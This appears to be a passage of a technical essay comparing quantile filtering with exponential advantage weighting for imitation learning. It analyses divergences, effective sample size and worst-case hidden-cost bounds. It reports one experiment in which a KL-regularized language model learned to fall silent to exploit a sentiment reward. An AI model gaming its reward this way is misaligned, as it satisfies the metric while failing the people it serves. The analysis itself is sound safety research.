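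A KL budget solves part of this problem. If every score doubles, the temperature that meets the budget doubles too, and π stays the same. Squaring the scores still changes π, because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Researchers often set the temperature T by hand. Peng and colleagues used a fixed constant, and *AWAC* used 0.3 for tasks with a simulated robot hand and 1.0 for simulated walkers.

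T also doesn't directly specify how much data to keep, as the kept fraction does. A standard substitute is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the ten-demonstration example, T = 2 leaves the equivalent of 4.0 equally weighted demonstrations, but if the scores were twice as far apart, the same temperature would leave only 2.2. A designer who wants a particular amount of data can compute the effective sample size for several temperatures and pick the one that fits. This takes little effort once the scores exist, so the objection is mostly about convenience.

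### The missing normalizer

The derivation of AWR divides each weight by Z(s), but the algorithm leaves this factor out. According to *AWAC*, earlier work generally omitted it without giving a specific reason. The omission is harmless if the model is flexible enough to treat every situation separately, because it scales all the terms for a given situation by the same constant, which doesn't move the maximum. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* that such a model still learns the correctly normalized exponential distribution.

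Real networks have to compromise between situations, and leaving out the normalizer Z(s) affects how they do it. Suppose that one situation offers two equally likely actions with advantages of 1 and −1, and another offers two with advantages of 0.1 and −0.1. At T = 0.25, Z(s) is 27.3 in the first and 1.08 in the second, so without the normalizer the first situation has about 25 times as much total weight. Giving more weight to situations where the choice matters more may be sensible, but it isn't part of the original problem. The effect fades at high temperatures, because Z(s) is close to 1 wherever advantages are small compared with T.

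Omitting Z(s) also helps explain why the value baseline matters so much. With exact normalization, subtracting V(s) would change nothing, because Z(s) would cancel it. Without normalization or a baseline, at T = 10, a situation with returns around 100 would outweigh one with returns around 0 by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so training would concentrate on situations where everyone does well. Wang and colleagues therefore describe subtracting V(s) as an approximate normalization for each situation.

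*AWAC* reports an attempt to restore the normalizing factor Z(s), estimating it from ten sampled actions at a time. This lowered success on three tasks with a simulated robot hand, from 98% to 84% at turning a pen, from 95% to zero at opening a door and from 54% to zero at moving an object. The paper suggests that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction. The experiment is therefore evidence against a noisy normalizer, but it doesn't show what an exact one would do.

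Repeating the update also departs from the original problem, because each round of AWR measures distance from recent policies instead of the original demonstrations, so small moves add up. If the scores stay fixed and each new policy becomes the next μ, k rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(kU/T) before normalization. Five rounds at T = 2 are equivalent to one at T = 0.4. Zhu and colleagues blame this moving reference point for the instability they saw when they used AWR to fine-tune language models on newly generated answers. Peng and colleagues found that a large store of old experience slows the drift, though it can also slow learning. A single reweighting of a fixed set of human demonstrations avoids the problem because μ never changes.

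## How far each rule moves from the demonstrations

With the ten demonstrations, the top 20% filter reached a higher average score than exponential weighting at T = 2, but it also moved further from the data (1.61 nats against 0.64). A fair comparison requires setting both rules to the same strength. Strength can be measured in more than one way, and which rule does better depends on the measure.

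The filter's Rényi divergence from the demonstrations is log(1/q) at every order α, in line with the special case from van Erven and Harremoës. This follows from the Rényi formula because the filter's ratio w is always 0 or 1/q, so the average of w^α over the demonstrations is q · (1/q)^α. The result requires that the cutoff not split a demonstration. Keeping the top 25% of ten demonstrations means giving the third one half weight, so the nonzero ratios are 4, 4 and 2, and the KL divergence is 1.25 nats instead of log 4, or about 1.39.

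Under exponential weighting, the ratio keeps rising with the score, so the divergence rises with the order. How steeply it rises depends on how the scores are spread.

### Evenly spread scores

Suppose that the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and that T is small, say 0.1 or less. The ratio at score u is then

w(u) = (1/T) · exp(−(1 − u)/T),

apart from a negligible correction. The average score is 1 − T, and the largest ratio is 1/T, at a score of 1. The KL divergence is log(1/T) − 1, exactly one nat below the log of the largest ratio. The order-2 divergence lies between them at log(1/T) − log 2.

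A filter with q = 0.1 has an average score of 0.95, a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a largest ratio of 10. Exponential weighting has the same KL divergence when 1/T = 27.2. Its average score is then higher, at 0.963, but the best behaviours become 27 times as likely as in the demonstrations. Exponential weighting matches the filter's largest ratio when 1/T = 10, which gives a lower average score of 0.90 and a KL divergence of only 1.30 nats.

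### Scores with a tail

Uniform scores stop at 1, which limits the ratio. Standard normal scores have no upper limit. Multiplying their bell curve by exp(u/T) and completing the square gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on 1/T. The ratio is

w(u) = exp(u/T − 1/(2T²)),

and the divergence of order α is α/(2T²), from van Erven and Harremoës's formula for two normal distributions. It grows in proportion to the order, without limit.

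With q = 0.01, the filter keeps scores above 2.33, and their mean is 2.67. Exponential weighting with the same KL divergence from the demonstrations, 4.61 nats, gives a mean score of 3.03. At that score, it multiplies the demonstrations' density by 100, the same factor the filter applies to every score it keeps. The factor for exponential weighting rises to about 1,900 at a score of 4 and 39,000 at a score of 5.

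Exponential weighting's higher average comes entirely from the far tail. About one in six of its draws scores above 4, compared with one in 316 under the filter. But 24% of its draws fall below the filter's cutoff.

| Scores | Rule | Average score | KL (order 1) | Order 2 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Filter, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Uniform | Exponential, same KL | 0.963 | 2.30 | 2.61 | 27 |
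| Uniform | Exponential, same largest ratio | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 10 |
| Normal | Filter, q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 100 |
| Normal | Exponential, same KL | 3.03 | 4.61 | 9.21 | no limit |

The table has no row for normal scores with equal largest ratios, because no temperature gives exponential weighting a finite one.

Each rule wins under the divergence it was built for, as the optimality proofs require, so the dispute is really about which divergence matters.

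### How much data is left

Training gives one reason to care about the order-2 divergence. In the formula for the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², the numerator approaches N² as the number of demonstrations N grows, because the ratios average 1. The denominator approaches N times the mean squared ratio, so the effective sample size is about

N / (mean of w² over μ) = N · exp(−D₂).

Iso and Wang (2026) use this relation in *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* to judge programs that generate configurations of physical fields.

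For the filter, the mean squared ratio is q · (1/q)² = 1/q, which leaves qN demonstrations, the number it keeps. For exponential weighting of normal scores at the same KL divergence, D₂ is 2 log(1/q), which leaves the equivalent of q²N. With a million demonstrations and q = 0.01, the filter trains on 10,000 examples and exponential weighting on the equivalent of 100. The gap is much smaller for uniform scores, where the two equal-KL rules in the table leave 10% and 7.4% of the data.

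The effective sample size matters because training follows a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model, averaged over examples. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of a weighted average gradient as roughly the variance of one example's gradient divided by the effective sample size, provided that weights and gradients are only weakly correlated. In the example with a million demonstrations, the variance would be 100 times as large with exponential weighting as with the filter, and the typical error ten times as large.

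They also saw this go wrong when they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics, using answers from a version of the model up to ten updates old and weighting each answer to correct for the delay. The effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the two versions rose sharply and accuracy collapsed, even though the weights were capped at 8. These weights came from the delay and did not depend on scores, so the experiment shows the danger of very uneven weights in general but provides little evidence about how often exponential weighting by score produces them.

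A third comparison sets the two rules to equal effective sample size. With uniform scores, exponential weighting at T = 0.05 has an effective sample size of 10% of the data and averages 0.95, the same as the filter. With normal scores and an effective sample size of 1%, the filter averages 2.67 and exponential weighting 2.15. Neither rule gives the highest possible average under a limit on the order-2 divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the best weights for that limit in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The weights are zero up to a cutoff and then rise linearly with the score.

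### Is variance the right worry?

Statisticians call the underlying problem importance sampling, which means estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that variance often overstates the number of samples needed. They prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on how much log w varies under π.

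By that standard the two rules are closer. Both need about 100 samples in the normal example, whereas the variance calculation would suggest 10,000 for exponential weighting. The filter's figure of 100 needs no extra factor, because log w is constant on the demonstrations it keeps. For exponential weighting, log w has a standard deviation of 3.03, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplies w by 21, so the real requirement could easily be a couple of thousand samples.

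Relying on the KL figure has drawbacks. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of how to estimate the chances of rare events, points out that averaging the logarithm of the weights dampens the rare large ones. The KL divergence can therefore be finite even when the variance is infinite. The study also shows that the error bound in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times for the error of an ordinary average.

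Learning theory gives a similar result. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, bounds the gap between a model's weighted training error and its true error under π, for errors between 0 and 1. When the ratios have an upper limit, the bound depends on the mean squared ratio and the largest ratio, and it shrinks as N^(−1/2). For the filter, both quantities equal 1/q, so the bound is the ordinary one for qN examples. When the ratios have no upper limit but the mean squared ratio is finite, the paper gives a bound that shrinks a little more slowly, as N^(−3/8).

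Their demonstration of the difference used two-dimensional data from overlapping bell curves. The largest ratio was infinite in both cases. When the training data was three-quarters as wide as the target, the mean squared ratio was finite and learning succeeded. When it was only 0.3 times as wide, the mean squared ratio was infinite, and the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training examples. Learning can therefore succeed even when the largest ratio is infinite, which counts in favour of exponential weighting.

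Small data sets bring a more basic problem. Among 1,000 demonstrations with normal scores, the highest is usually around 3.2, but more than 40% of the ideal exponential distribution in the table lies above that. No weighting can make a learner imitate behaviour that nobody recorded. The advantage of 3.03 over 2.67 is partly out of reach, and the few highest-scoring recordings have to stand in for the missing tail. (The formula q²N gives 0.1 here. A real effective sample size is never below 1, so this is a sign that N is too small for the formula.)

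In practice, variance may still not be what limits a system. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested this on simulated robots with data collected for several different tasks. It compared AWAC, which weights the examples within each batch, with a version that samples them by weight instead. Network size mattered far more than batch noise. Scores were totaled over four kinds of robot, and matching the best recorded run everywhere would give 400. With large networks, the weighted version scored 356 and the sampled version 331. With a small network, the weighted version scored only 276.

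That result covers only one of the two sources of variance. Drawing examples by weight cannot add new demonstrations, so if one recording has most of the weight, the learner still trains mostly on that recording. Limiting the scores helps. The limits that the garment-folding system in *Learning to Fold* puts on advantages keep the effective sample size from falling below about 7% of the data.

### What each distance overlooks

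Outside training, the two measures fail in opposite ways. The KL divergence can stay small even when rare behaviour becomes much more likely. Suppose a system copies its demonstrators 99% of the time and spends the other 1% on something they would do once in a trillion tries. That behaviour has become ten billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, about a third of its value for exponential weighting at T = 2 in the ten-demonstration example. The order-2 divergence is 18.4 nats. A filter with q = 0.1 could not produce such a system, because it can make a behaviour at most ten times as likely.

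A cap on the largest ratio can rule out a reweighting that changes almost nothing. If a reweighting raises the probability of one behaviour from one in a billion to one in a million and leaves everything else nearly alone, the largest ratio is 1,000. A cap of 100 would rule it out, although an observer could watch hundreds of thousands of runs without noticing the change. Rejecting it makes sense only if that behaviour could be bad enough to matter at one in a million.

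No divergence distinguishes important changes from unimportant ones. Iso and Wang built two samplers with similar effective sample sizes. One had a 32% error in the large-scale property they cared about, and the other had none because its mistakes were all in fine detail. Similarly, a robot policy could be many nats from its demonstrators because it holds its wrist differently throughout a task, while a much closer policy could differ from them in whether it stops for a person.

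### Counting selection in bits

Dividing nats by log 2 converts them to bits, so the filter's distance is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 for q = 0.1 and 6.6 for q = 0.01. One objection, from an online forum, is that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers fail too.

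The argument requires showing that each kind of agent can match the other's score. To match a quantilizer, the optimizer uses a pseudorandom generator to produce a reproducible list of behaviours drawn from μ. About one in every 1/q entries belongs to the top fraction, so the first few multiples of 1/q entries almost certainly include one. Specifying its position takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

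For the other direction, the objection assumes that random behaviour produces any particular n-bit plan about once in 2ⁿ tries, so the best such plan has probability about 2⁻ⁿ under μ. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability samples only behaviours that score at least as well as that plan.

This second step fails when μ is human behaviour. A short computer program may be an excellent way to raise the score even though practically nobody would write it. Its probability under μ is then far below 2⁻ⁿ, so the filter is very unlikely to choose it. Seven bits of selection can only pick among about 128 things a person might do, whereas seven bits of unrestricted output can select any of 128 messages, including ones no person would send.

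The first step holds for human behaviour, but it is much less worrying than it sounds. Suppose an optimizer of any ability picks one entry from a fresh list of n draws from μ. The optimizer can only pick a behaviour that appears on the list, so a behaviour's probability rises by at most a factor of n, the same cap as for a filter with q = 1/n. This cap holds even if the optimizer always picks the best entry, a method called best-of-n sampling. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the KL divergence of this method is at most log n − 1 + 1/n. The cap requires a fresh list for each pick, because an optimizer given a fixed list would choose the same entry every time.

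Exponential weighting has no equivalent limit in bits. In the normal example it also averages 6.6 bits, but log₂ w is 10.9 bits at a score of 4 and 15.2 bits at a score of 5. An optimizer choosing from any fixed number of fresh draws could not reproduce those ratios at arbitrarily high scores.

The objection is stronger when the base distribution is poor. If people steering a robot by remote control make coffee half the time, one bit is enough to select the successes. But if the base distribution is random motor commands and one sequence in 2⁵⁰ makes coffee, the filter needs 50 bits, and the cap of 2⁵⁰ gives very little protection.

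It also applies when the filter acts on each decision separately, because the ratios multiply, which means the bits add. A hundred independent decisions at q = 0.01 give 664 bits of selection, enough to encode an 83-character message at 8 bits per character.

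## What each rule guarantees about hidden costs

A designer who keeps 1,000 recordings out of 10,000 can't add any harm by doing so. At worst, the 1,000 contain all the harm that was in the 10,000, and the average harm per recording is ten times what it was. Taylor's guarantee for the filter makes the same point about probabilities, and the proof takes two lines:

Σ π(a) c(a) = Σ μ(a) w(a) c(a)

≤ (1/q) · Σ μ(a) c(a).

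The first line is the definition of w. The second replaces each ratio with its cap, 1/q. If no cost is negative, this replacement cannot lower the sum. A top 10% filter therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of its demonstrations, and a top 1% filter at most 100 times, as MIRI reports in its summary of Taylor's results.

The designer doesn't need to know what c measures or which behaviours are harmful. The only requirement besides c ≥ 0 is that the demonstrators' average harm, k, is tolerable when multiplied by 1/q. The bound is often pessimistic. If harm is unrelated to the score, neither rule changes its average, and if harmful behaviour tends to score badly, both rules reduce it.

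### Why the largest ratio counts

Taylor also proved a converse for any reweighting of the demonstrations. Let a* be the behaviour with the largest ratio, w_max. Suppose an adversary who has seen the weights sets the hidden cost to k/μ(a*) for a* and to zero for everything else. The average cost is then k in the demonstrations and k · w_max after reweighting. No other cost function that averages k in the demonstrations has a higher average after reweighting, because no ratio is above w_max. So if a designer knows only k, the worst-case average cost after reweighting is exactly k · w_max.

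A designer who wants the worst case to be at most k/q must keep every ratio at or below 1/q. Of the rules that meet this limit, the top-fraction filter has the highest average score.

The converse also applies to some methods that sound cautious. An agent that picks the single action with the highest sum of score and log-probability under μ puts all its probability on that action, so the ratio can be huge. Carey makes this objection to algorithms that choose one action by adding an imitation term to the reward, and notes that their possible loss is unbounded when actions form a continuum. Exponential weighting avoids putting all its probability on one action because its KL penalty also depends on how concentrated π is.

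If the designer can put a figure on k in the same units as the score, the bound also determines how much to keep. The filter guarantees an average of score minus hidden cost of at least

(average score of the kept demonstrations) − k/q.

In the example of ten demonstrations scored from 1 to 10, suppose k = 1. Keeping only the best one guarantees 10 − 10 = 0, plain imitation guarantees 4.5, and keeping the top 40% or 50% guarantees 6.0. Exponential weighting guarantees about 5.0 at its best temperature. Another demonstration is worth keeping whenever its score is above the guarantee without it, so the best cutoff score falls as k rises. Once k reaches 4.5, no filter has a higher guarantee than plain imitation. The accuracy of these calculations depends on the designer's guess at k, which is the average of something they haven't measured.

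### What a budget in nats guarantees

A limit on the KL divergence gives a different kind of guarantee. The identity behind exponential weighting showed that no distribution's average score, minus T times its KL divergence, can exceed T log Z. The algebra works equally well with the hidden cost in place of the score. If KL(π‖μ) ≤ D, then for every positive number s,

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ s · [log Σ μ(a) exp(c(a)/s) + D].

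This is the variational bound, and the best choice of s makes it exact, meaning that some distribution within the budget reaches it or comes arbitrarily close. Risk analysts call the bound at that s the entropic value-at-risk. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, present it for a budget of log(1/q) nats, the same distance that the filter moves. They also give the worst distribution, which is μ exponentially weighted by the cost itself. Weighting by score comes close to this worst case if the score rises and falls with the hidden cost.

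The conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction q, gives the corresponding bound when the ratios are capped at 1/q. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2020) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* that the entropic value at risk is never smaller at the same level. If no ratio w exceeds 1/q, the average of log w cannot exceed log(1/q), so every distribution that obeys the cap is also within the KL budget, which allows other distributions too. In their work, a higher risk estimate makes a robot stay farther from randomly moving obstacles, but for a designer choosing a reweighting rule, it only means a weaker guarantee.

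How much weaker the guarantee is depends on the distribution of the cost. The table compares a cap of 100 with a budget of log 100, or 4.61 nats, for three kinds of hidden cost.

| Hidden cost in the demonstrations | Average | 100 × average | Worst case, ratios ≤ 100 | Worst case, KL ≤ log 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 1 | 100 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x ≥ 1 | 2 | 200 | 20 | no limit |
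| Costs 1 with probability one in a million, otherwise 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.38 |

The first row shows the KL budget's best case. When the hidden cost is well-behaved, the KL budget allows at most 7.6 units of harm, which is only about a third more than the cap allows and far less than the 100 a designer would have to allow for if they knew only the average cost. But a designer can rely on the 7.6 only if they know how the hidden cost is distributed.

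In the second row the cost is heavy-tailed, with extreme values so common that the average of exp(c/s) is infinite for every s. The variational bound then gives no guarantee. A distribution can shift a small probability ε onto behaviour with a cost above x, which adds about εx to the average cost but uses only about 2ε log x nats. Choosing a large enough x can therefore make the harm arbitrarily large within any budget. The filter's guarantee, by contrast, requires only that the average cost be finite.

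### When the cost has a known maximum

A designer who knows that c never exceeds some maximum M can use Pinsker's inequality. It limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, to the square root of half the KL divergence. It follows that

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ μ(a) c(a) + M · √(D/2).

This bound needs no exponential moments, but it is useful only for small budgets. At two nats the square root reaches 1 and the bound equals the full cost M, which the designer already knew. A budget of 4.61 nats is far above two, so the bound adds no information there.

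Even for small budgets, the bound is poor protection against rare harm. With D = 0.02, it allows any event to become ten percentage points more likely, even one with a probability of one in a million. The true limit on that event's probability is about 0.29%. A rise from almost nothing to 1% counts the same in total variation as a rise from 50% to 51%, so the measure doesn't reflect how unlikely the event was before.

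*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger reason not to use total variation as the constraint itself. It proves that if an agent maximizes its score within a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of people the designer trusts. A KL limit is much better in this respect. Like the filter, it also keeps anything impossible under μ impossible.

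### A one-in-a-million disaster

If a disaster has a one in a million probability in the demonstrations, the top 1% filter raises this to at most one in ten thousand, even if the disaster has the highest score.

To see what a KL budget allows, sort all behaviour into two groups, disaster and no disaster, and let p′ be the probability of disaster after reweighting. Merging behaviours into groups can't increase the KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between two yes-or-no events, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) writes out, must therefore fit the budget:

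p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

With D = log 100, the largest p′ that satisfies this is 0.38. A budget equal to the filter's distance therefore allows the probability of a disaster to rise from one in a million to more than a third.

Going from one in a million to 38% multiplies the probability by about 380,000, but the KL divergence counts only the log of that, 12.9, and only for the 38% of draws in which the disaster occurs. Making the disaster rarer to begin with doesn't help much:

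| Probability in the demonstrations | Limit with the top 1% filter | Limit with a KL budget of log 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in ten thousand | 38% |
| One in a billion | One in ten million | 25% |
| One in a trillion | One in ten billion | 18% |

A tighter budget can give exponential weighting the same guarantee as the filter, but it leaves almost no room to raise the average score. Keeping the one-in-a-million disaster at or below one in ten thousand takes a budget of about 0.00036 nats. With normally distributed scores, exponential weighting on that budget raises the average by 0.027 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% filter. Divergences that give large ratios more weight are better suited to limiting increases in rare risks. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses the Rényi family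 for its bounds on rare events.

### How close exponential weighting comes to 38%

The budget allows a disaster probability of at most 38%, and exponential weighting reaches that limit only if the score ranks the disaster highest and doesn't distinguish between other behaviours. For example, if the disaster scores 1 and all other behaviour scores 0, then T = 0.075 uses exactly log 100 nats and gives the disaster a probability of 38%. The weighting doesn't change how likely the other behaviours are relative to each other, so the whole budget goes into making the disaster more likely.

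If the score also separates ordinary behaviour, part of the KL divergence comes from reweighting that behaviour. Suppose the disaster is the top one-millionth of a normal distribution of scores, and choose T so that the KL divergence is again log 100. The disaster's probability is then about 4.3%. If the scores are uniformly distributed instead, it is only 0.027%. The danger of exponential weighting therefore depends heavily on the shape of the score distribution, whereas the filter gives a probability of 0.01% in all three cases.

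Exponential weighting also has a linear bound of its own whenever the score has a maximum, U_max. No ratio can then exceed exp(U_max/T)/Z, so

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ [exp(U_max/T)/Z] · Σ μ(a) c(a).

This bound has the same form as the filter's, with a different multiplier, and holds for every c ≥ 0. If the reward has a maximum, the bound also covers a language model that reaches the KL-penalized optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives.

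Under exponential weighting, the multiplier depends on the score's range, on T and, through Z, on the data. If the designer knows only that scores run from 0 to 1, Z could be barely above 1, and guaranteeing a largest ratio of 100 takes T = 0.217. If the scores turn out to be evenly spread, the average score is then only 0.79, against 0.995 for a filter with the same guarantee. A designer who knew about the even spread in advance could have used T = 0.01, which also keeps the largest ratio at 100 and averages 0.99. With the filter, the designer chooses the multiplier, 1/q, before collecting any data.

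When the scores have no maximum, as with a normal distribution, no multiplier on the average cost k limits the expected harm after exponential weighting. For any k above zero, an adversary can make that harm as large as desired by putting the cost far enough out in the tail.

These risks are smaller when the set of demonstrations is finite. A learner that only reweights 10,000 recordings can increase the weight on any one of them by a factor of at most 10,000, by putting all the weight on it. There is a 1% chance that at least one of the recordings shows a one-in-a-million disaster. Averaged over the possible data sets, the learner's chance of imitating the disaster is therefore at most 1% under any weighting, and at most one in ten thousand under the top 1% filter. This protection comes from the size of the data set, and it disappears if the system reweights the outputs of a model that can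 produce behaviour nobody recorded.

### A budget spent on silence

Cohen and colleagues write that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. The one-in-a-million example shows that this requires a KL budget much smaller than log(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability under the base policy. In that example, log(1/p) is 13.8 nats. Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their experiment.

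In one experiment, a language model was trained to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Another copy of the model wrote the student's lines. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget, measured from the original model. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides have been silent for a few turns, the original model also predicts more silence. The teacher therefore used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, it learned the same behavior less reliably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat version 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

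A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a model always do something that the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations. A filter with q = 1/22,000 could do the same, so the experiment doesn't favour one rule over the other. It does show that a modest-sounding number of nats can allow a complete change of behaviour.

The limit also has to cover the whole task. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies became no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. Per-step ratios multiply, so a limit that seems strict at each step may allow almost anything by the end. The exception is when the decisions are independent and the hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each. In that case, the factor of 1/q still holds for the total when filtering step by step. This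 guarantee fails for harms that come from a combination of steps, each of them harmless alone.

### Guarantees relative to a model of people

All these bounds compare π with μ. If μ is a trained model of human behaviour, they limit how much worse the system can be than that model, which may differ from how much worse it is than people.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Training a model to predict people makes KL(people‖model) small. This penalizes the model for giving too little probability to things people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things they never do. When a careful predictor has seen nothing similar, it should give some probability to things people would never do, especially simple behaviours such as staying silent. An optimizer can then select those behaviours and make them more likely. If the model gives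 a one-in-a-thousand chance to something people would never do, a top 1% filter may raise that to one in ten.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible predictors assigns to it. If one of these predictors is correct, the model never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action, so a KL limit or a cap on ratios relative to the model is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The lowest probabilities generally add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this model.

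Ganguly and Křetínský consider it a drawback that impossible events stay impossible. They study a planner that prepares for the worst world within some distance of its current beliefs. If those beliefs give a catastrophe zero probability, the probability stays zero under any KL budget, and raising the catastrophe's cost from 50 to 1,000 did not change the planner's estimate of the risk. They instead measure distance by how far probability has to move between outcomes. A planner's zero is a guess about the world that may be wrong, but the demonstrators' zeros protect an imitator as long as those probabilities really are zero.

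### Hidden benefits

So far the hidden cost c has never been negative. Carey also considers scores that miss something good, which can make c negative. In Carey's robust reward problem, the designer knows the score U and the demonstrations, and knows that the average hidden cost in the demonstrations is at most k. The designer wants the rule with the highest guaranteed average of U − c, and which rule that is depends on the limits on c.

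**Benefits have a limit.** Suppose c is never below −b, so no behaviour has a hidden benefit greater than b. Then c + b is never negative, and the filter's bound applies to it. Subtracting b again gives an average hidden cost of at most

k/q + (1/q − 1) · b.

Carey proves that a filter still has the best guarantee in this case, but the second term can be large. If k = 0, b = 1 and q = 0.1, the bound is 9. It is reached when each demonstration in the kept tenth does 9 units of harm and each of the others does 1 unit of good. The demonstrators are then harmless on average, but the filter discards all the demonstrations that offset the harm.

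Now suppose that the hidden cost c is never above M but that hidden benefits can be of any size. An adversary can give every kept demonstration the full cost M and give the discarded ones large enough hidden benefits to bring the average cost back to k. The filter then guarantees only the average score of the demonstrations it keeps, minus M. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action also loses at most M, and it has a better score. Imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average score minus k.

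With the ten demonstrations and k = 1, the guarantees at a maximum harm of M = 3 are 7 for maximizing the score, 6.5 for the top 20% filter and 4.5 for imitation. At M = 8, they are 2, 1.5 and 4.5. Carey's proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating. The theorem as printed is worded to mean that no rule can guarantee more than maximizing or more than imitating, which can't be right, because imitation guarantees more than maximizing at M = 8.

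This result also applies to exponential weighting. The smallest ratio matters instead of the largest, because the adversary hides the benefits in the demonstrations whose probability the rule cuts most. Exponential weights are never zero, so some of the benefit always remains, but at T = 2 the lowest-scoring demonstration keeps only 4% of its original probability.

If neither hidden costs nor hidden benefits have a limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely. An adversary can attach a huge cost to the first group and a huge benefit to the second so that they cancel in the demonstrations. After reweighting they no longer cancel, and the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large by increasing both. This applies to even the mildest filter and to any finite temperature, however high.

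Which case is realistic depends on the task. A robot stacking blocks has few ways to do unexpected good, so a small b is plausible. In Video Pinball, Carey's penalty for trapping the ball is never negative, so b = 0. A small b is less plausible for decisions with large, unpredictable consequences. MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, because great harms and great benefits may then cancel out in the average, and the filter could separate them.

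Carey's negative results assume that the designer knows only the average of c and its limits. A designer who knew the whole distribution of c could ignore the benefits, because the worst the filter can do is keep the most harmful fraction q of the demonstrations, however much good the others do. Few designers will know that much about a harm they could not include in the score.

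## When the score is wrong or lucky

Taylor's 1/q bound on hidden costs holds for any score, even a wrong one, but it doesn't establish whether imitating demonstrations selected by a wrong score is worthwhile.

In the ten-demonstration example, a fault that raises the top score from 10 to 20 doesn't change which demonstrations the top 20% filter keeps, but it gives the mis-scored demonstration 99% of the probability under exponential weighting at T = 2. Since that demonstration really is the best, the average true score under exponential weighting rises from 8.5 to almost 10. But the effective sample size falls from 4.0 to 1.02, so the learner loses variety and in effect copies a single recording. If the fault instead gives a 20 to the demonstration that deserved a 3, the average true score is 6.5 under the filter and 3.1 under exponential weighting, compared with 5.5 for plain imitation.

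A KL budget limits the effect of a wrong score better than a fixed temperature does. Staying at 0.64 nats requires raising T from 2 to 6.1, which gives the mis-scored demonstration 54% of the weight. But that one demonstration uses nearly all of the budget. The ratio of the weight on a demonstration scored 9 to the weight on one scored 1 falls from 55 to 1 to less than 4 to 1, so the rule distinguishes much less between the other nine demonstrations.

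The problem grows with the size of the error. Suppose a language model has a million equally likely answers with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one equally likely nonsense answer that mistakenly scores 100,000. A top 1% filter outputs the nonsense about once in 10,000 tries. Exponential weighting needs a temperature of at least about 21,700 to make the nonsense that rare, and the best ordinary answer is then less than half a percent likelier than the worst. No temperature noticeably improves the ordinary answers while keeping the nonsense rare.

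### Scores with heavy tails

A single absurd score may be a fault that somebody can find and fix, but heavy-tailed scores routinely produce extreme values. For example, suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x ≥ 1. The weight exp(x/T) grows faster than any power of x shrinks, so the normalizer Z is infinite at every temperature T, and exponential weighting of the full distribution is undefined.

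A finite data set always has a finite Z, but the demonstration with the largest score tends to get most of the weight. With 10,000 demonstrations from this distribution, the top score is typically around 120 and the second around 77. At T = 10, the top demonstration gets about 90% of the weight. At T = 20 it gets less than 4%, and the rest is spread almost evenly, as in plain cloning. The useful range of temperatures is narrow, and it shifts as the data set grows. With a hundred times as many demonstrations, the highest scores are typically ten times higher, and T = 20 gives practically all the weight to one demonstration.

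The filter has no such trouble. Its top 1% consists of the scores above 10, which average 20.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

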